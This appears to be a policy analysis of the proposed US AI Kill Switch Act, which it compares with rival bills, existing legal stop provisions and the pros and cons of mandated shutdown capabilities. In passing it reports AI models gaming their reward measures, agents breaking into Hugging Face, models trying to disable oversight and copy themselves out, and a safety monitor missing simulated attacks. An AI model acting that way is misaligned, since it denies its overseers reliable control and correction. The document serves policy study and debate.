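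A clause on minor violations might weaken the penalties further. A technical defect that leads to a violation "is not considered a violation" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late report or a faulty monitoring tool, but the clause applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. Read literally, it would protect a company whose off-switch failed during an emergency and stayed broken for four weeks. A court might reject that reading because it would defeat the purpose of the bill.

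The bill sets no expiry date for an order and does not describe the conditions for resuming service. Suppose the company in the example finds the fault on 10 March and repairs it by 20 March. Its 48 hours to petition the department would have ended long before, and the appeals court would be reviewing whether the department had been entitled to issue the order, which it may well have been. The company could ask the department to withdraw the order, but the bill would not require the department to answer, specify what evidence it wanted, or reconsider the order. After 30 April, the company could also no longer challenge the order in court under the bill. It would still have the weights, but the department would decide whether and when the shutdown ended.

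### Supporters, a competing bill and progress in Congress

The advocacy groups AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI endorsed the bill when Lieu and Moran introduced it. The release from Ted Lieu's office also quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute in support. The endorsers mostly argued that a reliable off-switch is an ordinary safety measure that the law does not yet guarantee. The release cites polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As the release describes it, the poll measured support for the capability, not for letting Homeland Security decide when companies use it.

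On the same day, six members of the House introduced a competing bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would give the Secretary of Commerce a comparable power to issue orders when a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains this as a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, from certain kinds of incident. Commerce could therefore act before any harm occurred, but only against much larger dangers. Its orders could halt training and a company's internal use of a model, or restrict only particular users and purposes. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding, and every order would have to state the criteria for ending it. The summary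 lists no duty to build a shutdown capability in advance. The two bills conflict as written, because the FRONTIER Act would bar every other federal restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk unless the law behind it expressly refers to the act's section on emergency orders. H.R. 9917 contains no such reference. If Congress passed both, Homeland Security could still order a shutdown because a model had concealed something harmless from its monitors, but perhaps not because a disaster was imminent.

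The FRONTIER Act went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). H.R. 9917 went to the House Homeland Security Committee, where it remained at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber, which gave him more influence over what the House votes on. He told Bloomberg Government that month that Congress could pass the bill in the "lame duck session", the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. If the bill does not pass by then, it lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

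*Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 8 December that Lieu planned to release another bill, on AI safety, testing and disclosure, before the end of the year. It would set federal standards that states could strengthen, whereas the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new duties in several areas. At an event on 1 December, Lieu argued that Congress should set broad principles and let agencies carry them out, because specific requirements could need revising as the technology changes. H.R. 9917 takes this approach by leaving the graduated measures and the yearly definitions to the department. Lieu also said he expected a Democratic House to hold more hearings and votes on AI, so H.R. 9917 may have a better chance in 2027 than it had in its first five months.

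## Stop requirements already in force

The governor vetoed SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act is still a bill, but several governments have already enacted laws that require or permit someone to stop an AI system. Perez searched forty instruments for such provisions, and the October 2026 version of that survey is a useful guide to what they require.

The survey covers laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies written mainly to govern AI systems or services. It leaves out laws about older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that ban a particular output. A provision counts if it gives somebody the power to order a halt, or requires somebody to carry one out or make one possible. Suspending a single user does not count, because the service keeps running for everyone else, so the survey omits some of the narrowest halts in existing law.

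Only seven of the forty instruments contain a binding stop provision, but that ratio makes such provisions look rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots with much the same content, and others are standards or voluntary policies. If the chatbot laws are counted once and only national and regional instruments are included, the figure is seven of sixteen. A survey of AI laws also leaves out powers that governments have under other laws, such as the export controls on which the June directive against Anthropic rested.

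The table sorts the main provisions of the seven by whether they require a built-in ability to stop, require a private party to stop, or let a public authority order a stop.

| Provision | Kind | What it requires or allows | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, art. 14(4)(e) | Built-in capability | Human overseers can stop a high-risk system | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 inside regulated products |
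| EU AI Act, art. 26(5) | Private duty | An organisation suspends its own use of a risky system | As above |
| EU AI Act, art. 93(1)(c) | Public power | The Commission has a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | 2 August 2026 |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, art. 60(3) | Public power | An agency head requests an emergency shutdown | 2020 |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI, art. 40(3) | Public power | The science minister orders a company to end a violation | 22 January 2026 |
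| Vietnam, Law on AI, art. 12 | Private duty and public power | Suspension or recall after a serious incident | 1 March 2026 |
| Vietnam, Law on AI, art. 35 | Public power | Suspension of older systems during a transition | 1 March 2026 |
| China, generative AI measures, arts. 14 and 21 | Private duty and public power | Stopping illegal content; suspending a service | 15 August 2023 |
| China, human-like AI measures, arts. 24 and 30 | Private duty and public power | Limiting or stopping a service | 15 July 2026 |
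| California, AI Transparency Act | Private duty | Revoking a licence and ending the licensee's use | 2 August 2026 |

### Capabilities built in beforehand

The EU AI Act is the only one of the seven that expressly requires a company to build in a way to stop the system. The duty applies to "high-risk" systems, a category defined mainly by use. It includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act instead select systems largely by how much they cost to develop. Under the EU Act, even a cheap program that ranks job applicants will need a stop function, while the most expensive general-purpose model will need one only when somebody builds it into a high-risk system.

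The duty is also looser than the phrase "stop button" suggests. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to enable human overseers to stop it "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to put in place. The system must halt in a "safe state", which the Act does not define. A program that ranks applicants can presumably stop safely by producing no more rankings. Abruptly stopping one that helps to balance an electricity grid could cause an accident, so somebody has to work out the safe state in advance.

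None of this applies yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force and amended the Act. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems embedded in products have until 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, which explains that legislators wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines first. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the new timetable as covering deployers as well as providers, so the duty to suspend use in article 26(5) is also postponed. The amendment did not change the wording of article 14.

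Vietnam's AI law comes close to requiring a shutdown capability but does not mention one explicitly. In the government portal's translation (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them and intervene. Article 7 forbids obstructing or disabling the mechanisms for doing so. An inspector could reasonably read "intervention" as including a full shutdown, but a company could argue that the ability to override individual decisions is enough.

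Korean agencies have been able for years to ask companies to use the 2020 statute's emergency shutdown function. The newer Framework Act on AI mentions that function only once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

Montana considered a real shutdown duty but dropped it. The bill first put before the Montana Legislature (2025) would have required organisations that use AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", according to the deleted clause quoted in MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. They would also have had to test a plan for running the facility without the AI, including a fallback. Neither SB 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act requires such a test, which would have addressed the danger that a shutdown does more damage than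 the fault that prompted it.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), as enacted, requires infrastructure operators only to develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying an AI system. The Act may make it harder to impose a shutdown duty later, because state and local restrictions on the lawful use of computing must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The Act's examples of such an interest include requiring infrastructure operators to write a risk policy, but not requiring a shutdown capability. The list is open-ended, so a court might still accept a shutdown duty. The Act does not restrict federal law.

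### Duties on companies to stop

Once article 26(5) applies, it will require a deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system if the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. The deployer will also have to inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. A hospital that suspected its triage software of misjudging patients would have to stop using it, but other hospitals could continue, so the halt would be too narrow if the fault lay in the software itself. The Act separately requires a provider to correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that the provider has reason to think breaches the Act.

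Perez points out that the deployer must judge the risk using instructions the provider wrote, with no independent way to find faults. The duties can also fall on the wrong company, because a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the legal provider even if another company trained the model and still runs it. The original developer must then give the new provider information and reasonable technical access, but the Act requires this help mainly for checking that the system complies, not for stopping it.

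Vietnam requires developers and providers to promptly fix, suspend or recall a system after a "serious incident". In VGP's translation, the definition of that term includes events that only pose a risk of significant harm, whether to life, property or public order. A company may therefore have to suspend a system before anybody is hurt. Perez contrasts this trigger too sharply with one based on risk.

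China's 2023 measures on generative AI mainly address content. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the problem, for example by further training. The model can keep answering other questions. The 2026 measures on human-like interactive services are closer to an emergency stop. A provider that discovers a major security threat must either limit the service's functions or stop providing it, and must store the relevant records. The measures do not require the provider to prepare for either step in advance.

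California's AI Transparency Act has the only American stop provision among the seven. If a licensee modifies a system so that its output can no longer carry a required disclosure of its origin, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering this, and the licensee must stop using the system. Other licensees are unaffected. No American AI law in the survey imposes a comparable duty for a danger more serious than a missing label.

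### Powers to order a halt

Article 93 gives the European Commission the only binding power among the seven that applies to general-purpose models as such. It took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, and the recent delay to the rules for high-risk systems does not affect it. The Commission may "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The request is effectively an order, because refusal can bring a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

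However, the power covers whether a model is on the market, not whether it is running. A company that serves its model over the internet could presumably comply with a withdrawal by blocking users in the EU while still running the model elsewhere. National authorities have similar market powers over high-risk systems, but these are slow, because an authority that finds a risk can give the operator up to fifteen working days to act before stepping in itself.

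Korea's article 60 applies much more narrowly, only when physical harm is imminent, but its chain of command is unclear. Any central agency may send a request to a developer, a service provider or an organisation using the technology, and no single agency is responsible for preparing for such requests. Perez therefore doubts that the power would work in an emergency. A company might also argue that having no shutdown function gave it good cause to refuse.

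The science minister's power under Korea's newer Act is even less useful in an emergency, because the minister can order a company to end a violation only after an investigation. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* announced a grace period of at least a year for administrative fines, so a company that ignored an early order might not have been fined.

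Vietnamese agencies can require the suspension, recall or reassessment of a system "when necessary" after a serious incident. Article 35 also lets the authority have systems that were already in operation on 1 March 2026 suspended or terminated if it determines that they pose a risk of serious harm. This power lasts for twelve months, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance, while operators bring their systems into line with the law. An authority can also suspend a system's use outside emergencies if it finds that the provider misdescribed the system's risk.

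Chinese regulators can suspend a service on looser grounds. Under the 2023 measures they can issue warnings, circulate criticism and order corrections, then suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct it or the circumstances are serious. Perez describes suspension as the last step in an escalation, but because of the word "or", regulators seem able to go straight to it in a serious case. The 2026 measures also let them suspend new registrations, which protects newcomers without cutting off existing users. For foreign services, the internet regulator can ask other bodies to take technical measures, presumably including blocking, so the state does not need the developer's cooperation.

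China and Korea gave officials the power to stop AI systems without first requiring companies to build in a shutdown capability. This complicates the argument that a built-in stop creates the temptation to use it. But the statutes don't show how much more often officials would intervene if stopping were easy.

All seven give little detail on how to carry out a halt, and none specifies who may authorise a restart. None sets the order in which to stop the parts of a system or provides for several firms to act at once, although stopping an agent may require it. None covers the chips or the power supply. Perez finds that only the Chinese record-keeping rule addresses preserving evidence, and only partly. Vietnam has since filled some of that gap by decree. According to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, providers and deployers there must preserve the relevant logs and data after a serious incident,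 and report urgent incidents within 72 hours.

### American laws that require a report

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill does not prescribe particular standards and asks developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage those risks. A company could describe a shutdown procedure in its framework, but the law does not require it to have such a procedure.

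SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. New York's RAISE Act, whose replacement text takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar reports to an office within the Department of Financial Services.

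The California and New York laws both count it as an incident if a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk. The company must then file a report. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a model that concealed its actions from a monitoring mechanism could be grounds for a federal shutdown order. Perez notes that neither state law specifies what officials should do after receiving a report or ensures that they have the expertise or authority to intervene. An official with an alarming report would have to persuade the company to stop or look for authority in another law. The public might not learn of the incident, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

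### What developers have promised

The leading developers' safety policies are mostly about whether to build or release a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026 commits the company to delay development and deployment "as needed" in two of three scenarios about its competitors. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company withholds deployment if the risk is unacceptable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to halt further development if a model reaches "Critical" capability, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Perez found no commitment in any of the three policies about halting a model already in use.

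OpenAI applied its policy in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but development continued. This graduated response shows how much discretion a company has in deciding what a promise to halt requires.

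Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard requires the people responsible for oversight to understand how to interrupt a system. Developers must describe how they would roll the system back or turn features off, and how long each change would take to reach every endpoint. But the standard does not require them to build those controls, and discontinuing an unfit system is only one of the options it gives them.

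The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains the firmest voluntary promise about released models. Companies may sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its systemic risks are unacceptable, but each company decides for itself whether they are acceptable.

Companies also stop work without having publicly promised to. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had rolled back training of its Mythos Preview model in February, after finding that the model was gaming the measures used to reward it. In April it froze some of its training environments. It did not announce either decision at the time.

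## The case that building the stop first keeps emergency action narrow

Governments can already interrupt AI services under laws written for other purposes, whether or not the developer has prepared for it. Supporters of a mandatory shutdown capability argue that preparation would make these interventions smaller and easier to undo. Their argument has four parts:

1. In an emergency, officials will act with whatever tools they have.
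2. If nobody has prepared better ones, those tools are blunt: banning a product, seizing equipment or cutting the power.
3. Controls built in advance let officials stop one function or one group of users, keep the model's weights and restore service later.
4. People write better conditions for a halt in calm times than they can improvise under pressure.

### Why an unprepared government acts bluntly

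The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lieu (2026), comes closest to making the whole argument in *AI is already too powerful*. He wrote that when the Commerce Department moved against Anthropic's models in June, Washington "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* predicted that without new legislation the government would have to resort to "ad hoc legal contortions", such as export controls and labelling companies as supply-chain risks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the government's legal authority plausible. If he is right, officials can act without a law written for the purpose, which supports the first part of the argument.

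Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that better laws would not have been enough in June, because Anthropic had no way to cut off only its foreign users.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists some last resorts that researchers might study for stopping an AI system that has spread to ordinary computers. They include shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. A developer's off-switch could prevent the need for such blunt measures only if somebody used it before the system spread, because it could not reach the copies on those computers.

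Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, examined whether a government could use each of 13 capabilities, such as containing a deployed model, quickly enough to make a difference in a crisis. They considered four kinds of hypothetical crisis: loss of control of an AI system, a seizure of power with AI's help, and biological and cyber attacks using AI. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that the government could not act in time without preparation. Existing institutions could handle parts of the biological and cyber crises but were weaker in the other two. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so the response would fail if any one of them were missing.

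These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, with at most two per capability, and the researchers describe the results as preliminary. The pilot supports preparing early, but it also suggests that a government would need many things besides a shutdown capability. A company could have a working off-switch that went unused because no agency had noticed the danger or knew it was responsible for responding.

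### What prepared controls would make possible

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) described controls ranging from blocking particular users to shutting the model down, three years before H.R. 9917 used the term "deployment corrections" in its heading. A developer could combine these controls to suit the danger. Filtering outputs might stop a model from giving out designs for a biological weapon, while limiting requests would slow a disinformation campaign.

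They illustrate this with an invented case. A company raises the hourly limit on customers' requests, and people start using its model to run agents. Some agents begin stealing trade secrets, and others help to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit but exempts customers on its existing list of safety-critical users, such as emergency services. It helps safety-critical customers missing from the list to switch to other systems. Several months later, after identifying the attackers and tightening its controls, it lifts the limit. The exemption works only because the company drew up the list before the emergency.

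Some narrow controls are already on sale. MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, has developed an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The switch blocks the credentials an agent needs. A bank could use a control like this to stop one faulty agent without interrupting the others.

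Companies also need to decide beforehand when to use their controls. Axios reports that OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face. An AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company has thus decided in advance to pause the activity when staff are unsure. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

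The same reasoning applies to governments. Lieu wrote, "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." A piece in War on the Rocks similarly criticized the June order, saying there was no "trusted, standardized process" for evaluating the government's claim and choosing a proportionate remedy. On that view, the process was wrong even if the government's technical case was sound.

### What the bill's supporters say

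Lieu promises that the government would "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". He compares the bill to kill switches and product recalls. The kill switch on a jet ski or in a factory is used by the operator, so it supports requiring developers to have a switch but not letting the government order its use. Recalls, such as those the federal highway-safety agency orders for defective cars, do support letting the government give such orders, but they do not depend on a switch built into every car. Neither comparison shows that officials become more restrained when a switch is available.

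The groups that endorsed the bill said little about narrow intervention. In the release from Ted Lieu's office, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI came closest to the preparedness argument, praising the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that developers that can shut down their agents "will ship faster" and win customers their competitors cannot. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that nobody should deploy an advanced model "without a reliable off switch". The group's announcement, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* (MacKenzie), describes the bill's shutdown provisions without mentioning any smaller measures.

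Connor Leahy of ControlAI argued that the government must be able to shut down AI systems that threaten national security, and called the bill a step towards addressing the risk of human extinction. ControlAI also supplied the text for 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, which urges voters to contact their representatives. It says the bill would require companies to submit systems for testing before deployment, but the bill as introduced does not require this.

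Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute cited controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. The institute had already asked for more than the bill provides. Anthony Aguirre argued in the institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) that software controls alone would not be enough for highly superhuman AI, and that people would need to control it through the chips. This argument concerns whether a stop would work, and someone could accept it without believing that officials would use the stop sparingly.

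### The "off switch" for AI development as a whole

Several papers from 2025 apply early preparation to the whole industry. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions needed to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers smarter-than-human AI likely to cause human extinction if developers build it soon. Because they see too little political support for a worldwide halt, they ask governments to "preserve the option to halt". They write that building the capacity "does not entail shutting down immediately" and that people can support it without agreeing about the risks.

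*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a set amount of computing by building limits into chips, tracking who owns them, and controlling their production and export. The paper is meant to show what a pause would require, and does not assume that governments are ready to adopt these measures.

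Barnett and colleagues also argue that targeted oversight before dangerous AI is released could "minimize future government intrusion", because regulating it afterward would require "much more invasive measures". They acknowledge that their proposals would still greatly expand international authority over AI development.

The point about timing also applies to a single developer. Nobody can build account controls or compile a list of safety-critical customers in the middle of an emergency, and a legislature can require them without deciding that any model is dangerous. The distinction between having the capacity and using it is even clearer for one company, because a developer's switch can go unused for years without affecting any customer. A worldwide system would have to track chips and inspect data centres from the start, and limits built into chips would restrict training every day.

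The long halt proposed in the papers is mainly meant to stop companies from developing more dangerous models, which could take decades of restrictions. The case for it does not apply to H.R. 9917, which deals with models already in use. "We don't slow down how they build their models," Lieu told CNBC.

The safeguards also differ. Barnett and Scher concede that governments could abuse an off switch "for authoritarian ends", and rely on careful design and enforcement by several countries to reduce the risk. Under H.R. 9917, one country's Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the orders. Barnett and Scher also want governments to build the switch because they believe the world should eventually use it. That makes the capacity harder to treat as neutral, and opponents of a halt have reason to take this into account.

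### Whether officials would choose the narrow tool

Supporters show that narrow controls are possible, but the weakest part of their argument is that they offer little evidence officials would choose them. An official who leaves a dangerous model running may be blamed for a disaster, while an unnecessary shutdown mostly hurts the company and its customers. Officials can also order a full shutdown without knowing which users or functions are causing the danger.

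It can be hard to tell which agents are misbehaving. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic's monitor missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and reliably caught only eight. If a company cannot identify them all, suspending the agents it has found may leave others running. An official might then reasonably order the company to stop every agent.

H.R. 9917 would do little to steer officials towards smaller measures. It requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, but the Secretary could order a shutdown without first finding that a narrower measure would fail. Lieu's promise to "restrict first" therefore depends on how the department and the courts interpret the proportionality requirement. Congress could write the promise into the bill by requiring that finding.

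The bill would also leave the government's older powers in place. Officials with a narrow tool could still use export controls instead, for instance because they disliked the new procedure or could not show that a covered incident had occurred. Officials do not always choose the narrowest measure available. In March, after Anthropic sought limits on how the Pentagon used its models, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to War on the Rocks, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that businesses using those models could no longer work with the department. The department could have simply stopped buying from Anthropic. This is limited evidence because it was a contract dispute rather than an emergency, but it is a reason not to assume that officials will show restraint.

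Even if officials chose smaller measures, they might intervene more often. O'Brien and colleagues want targeted controls partly because these would "lower the barrier" to precautionary action. Suppose that without a narrower tool, ten alarms would lead to one full shutdown affecting 100 million people. If officials instead suspended a million accounts after each alarm, far fewer people would lose access. But if each response affected 20 million people, the narrower tool would cause twice as much disruption as the shutdown. The case for preparation therefore depends on both how much smaller the interventions become and how often they happen.

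The controls must also match the distinction officials want to draw. H.R. 9917 would require the ability to suspend accounts, users or use patterns, but that would not have helped Anthropic identify which customers were foreign nationals. The bill might have helped if the government had instead asked Anthropic to block the technique that worried officials, provided the company could reliably recognise it.

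A law that requires only a full shutdown capability provides no tool for narrower action. SB 1047's clause would have made a halt faster and more reliable, which matters if a whole model is dangerous. But Anthropic could already take two models offline in June, and legally requiring that capability would not have preserved any customer's access.

Conditions written before a crisis can also turn out to be wrong. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, as Mengesha and colleagues note, yet the country's preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. H.R. 9917 may have a similar problem, because its definition of a covered incident fits the Hugging Face breach poorly. Mengesha and colleagues recommend preparing capabilities that would be useful in many crises. For a developer, that favours building several kinds of control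 and practising how to restore service over relying on a precise prediction of what will go wrong.

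## The case that a built-in stop makes broad intervention easier

Critics and supporters agree that officials use the tools they have in an emergency. A government that wants to halt a model now must find a legal basis, deal with a company that may not have prepared, and accept heavy disruption. These obstacles discourage officials from acting on weak evidence of danger. If a shutdown requirement removed them, officials might intervene more often, and sometimes for worse reasons.

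### Why cheaper halts could cause more disruption

This could happen even if every order became narrower. Suppose a model shows signs of danger, and doing nothing risks $10 billion of harm. A halt would prevent all of it but would cost the company, its customers and everyone who depends on them $1 billion. An official who compares the two should order the halt if the chance of harm is above 10 percent, because a tenth of $10 billion is $1 billion.

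Now suppose the company has built a targeted suspension that would prevent the same harm at a cost of $50 million. The official should then act on any alarm with a chance of harm above 0.5 percent. Weak alarms are probably much more common than strong ones, so assume one alarm a year passes the first threshold and thirty pass the second.

| | Full halt only | Targeted suspension available |
|---|---|---|
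| Cost of each order | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Chance of harm that justifies an order | Above 10% | Above 0.5% |
| Orders a year | 1 | 30 |
| Disruption a year | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |

Each order causes a twentieth as much disruption as before, but total disruption rises by half. The total would have fallen if fewer than twenty alarms had exceeded the lower threshold.

The extra orders are still worthwhile if officials weigh all the costs. Suppose each of the 29 weaker alarms carries a 2 percent chance of the $10 billion harm. If officials ignored them, the harm would average $5.8 billion a year, and suspensions would prevent it for $1.45 billion. Officials could also deal with the strongest alarm for $50 million instead of $1 billion. People would face more disruption but be better off overall.

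The objection therefore depends on officials who do not bear the costs or who have other aims. An official who counts only a tenth of the disruption, because the losses fall on others, would order a targeted suspension at any chance of harm above 0.05 percent, and so might impose $50 million in losses to prevent an average of $5 million in harm. The same official would also order full halts too readily, at any chance above 1 percent, and might impose $1 billion in losses to prevent an average of $100 million in harm. The worst mistaken suspension would waste about $45 million, and the worst mistaken halt about $900 million. Judged by these worst cases, the option of a targeted suspension makes such an official more harmful only if it leads to more than twenty times as many wasteful orders.

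Officials face pressure in both directions. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. An official who ignored an alarm could expect little sympathy from them. But the Trump administration has argued that onerous restrictions could make American companies less competitive, according to *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026). The proportionality requirement in the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would not force officials to weigh the disruption an order would cause.

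### Officials with other aims

A government could also order a halt to punish a company it disliked. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic suggests that this risk is real. The department labeled the company a supply-chain risk under a procurement statute that the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries such as Huawei, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. A federal judge found that the label was probably unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Meanwhile, OpenAI, a direct competitor, continued to work with the administration, according to AlterNet's *'Make users numb': Trump bill slammed as dangerous by right-wing think tank*.

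A shutdown order could do more damage than a procurement ban. The ban threatened Anthropic's business with the military and its contractors, while an order to stop a model would cut off all of that model's revenue at once. An official looking for a pretext could probably find one in H.R. 9917's loose definition of loss of control. The department might be able to pressure a company negotiating a government contract without issuing an order, since the company would know that the department could issue one.

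The government might also use the stop against a foreign rival by having an American company suspend that country's users during a trade or military dispute. The ability to suspend selected users would make this easier, though H.R. 9917 was not written for that purpose.

The best reply is that the Pentagon did not need a shutdown power to punish Anthropic. A government can try to use procurement law to hurt a company, and it can use export controls to deny AI to a rival, so withholding a shutdown power gives limited protection. H.R. 9917 would at least require some procedure for a shutdown order and let the company challenge it in court. The judge in the Pentagon case was willing to examine whether the government's stated reasons were its real ones, and another judge might do the same with a shutdown order.

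This reply is weaker on timing. A company may lose little if a court takes a month to restore its right to compete for contracts, but if a model is offline for a month, many customers may already have moved to a competitor. A government that expected to lose in court could still do lasting harm by ordering a shutdown before the ruling.

### The company's reluctance as a brake

Critics can fairly argue that preparing for a shutdown removes a useful check on shutdown orders, because a company with a tested switch has fewer excuses for delay. An unprepared company has reason to question an order. Its engineers may warn that a hospital depends on the model, or ask for time to find a narrower measure, and officials may discover in the meantime that the alarm was false.

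But H.R. 9917 would have the department send the company an order for its staff to carry out, rather than give the government its own switch. DW points out that even if the bill passes, a stop will still depend on profit-driven private companies cooperating. The company could still warn officials about the hospital, and if it had prepared for a shutdown, it would probably know more about who depended on the model.

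A lack of preparation is also an unreliable check on government intervention. In June, Anthropic took two models offline under an export-control order, although no statute had required it to prepare for such an order. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. If that is right, the company's reluctance is a poor substitute for legal limits.

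The objection is much stronger against proposals that would let officials act without the company. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that governments should have kill switches too, so that a regulator could stop several companies at once. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that would run only with valid authorisation. Slashdot describes a scheme in which a regulator could periodically renew a chip's licence, and the chip would slow down or stop working if the licence expired. The regulator could then halt a company's work by not renewing the licence. The company would have to persuade officials to act to keep its work going, whereas under H.R. 9917 officials have to act before anything stops.

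### Definitions and users beyond the original danger

In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to pass a separate kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) calls the bill the AI Emergency Button Act. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. According to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026), Paul argued that Congress needed more facts before writing rules for the whole economy, and asked whether every search engine or drug-prescription tool would need a shutdown switch. Kennedy argued that Congress would not get round to anything more comprehensive, which may be true but does not answer Paul's question about which tools would need a switch.

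The same question arises under H.R. 9917, because the Department of Homeland Security's yearly revisions could widen the definitions of covered companies and systems. The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security set the market price of computing used to determine whether a system has passed the $100 million threshold. In *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece for the cybersecurity outlet CyberScoop, O'Grady (2026) objects that the bill gives the department's cybersecurity agency "far too much discretion" over what counts as a risk from frontier AI. O'Grady also calls company revenue and computing power a poor proxy for how dangerous a rogue agent is.

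Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, said in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that the $500 million revenue threshold should reassure businesses that only use AI, because few companies will reach it. This is only partly reassuring, since the department could change the threshold by rule.

A better reply starts from O'Grady's complaint that revenue and computing power are poor proxies for danger. If they are, somebody has to be able to replace them, and an agency can do that faster than Congress. The agency's discretion also does not extend to the list of covered incidents, and Congress could limit it further by setting a minimum size below which no rule could apply.

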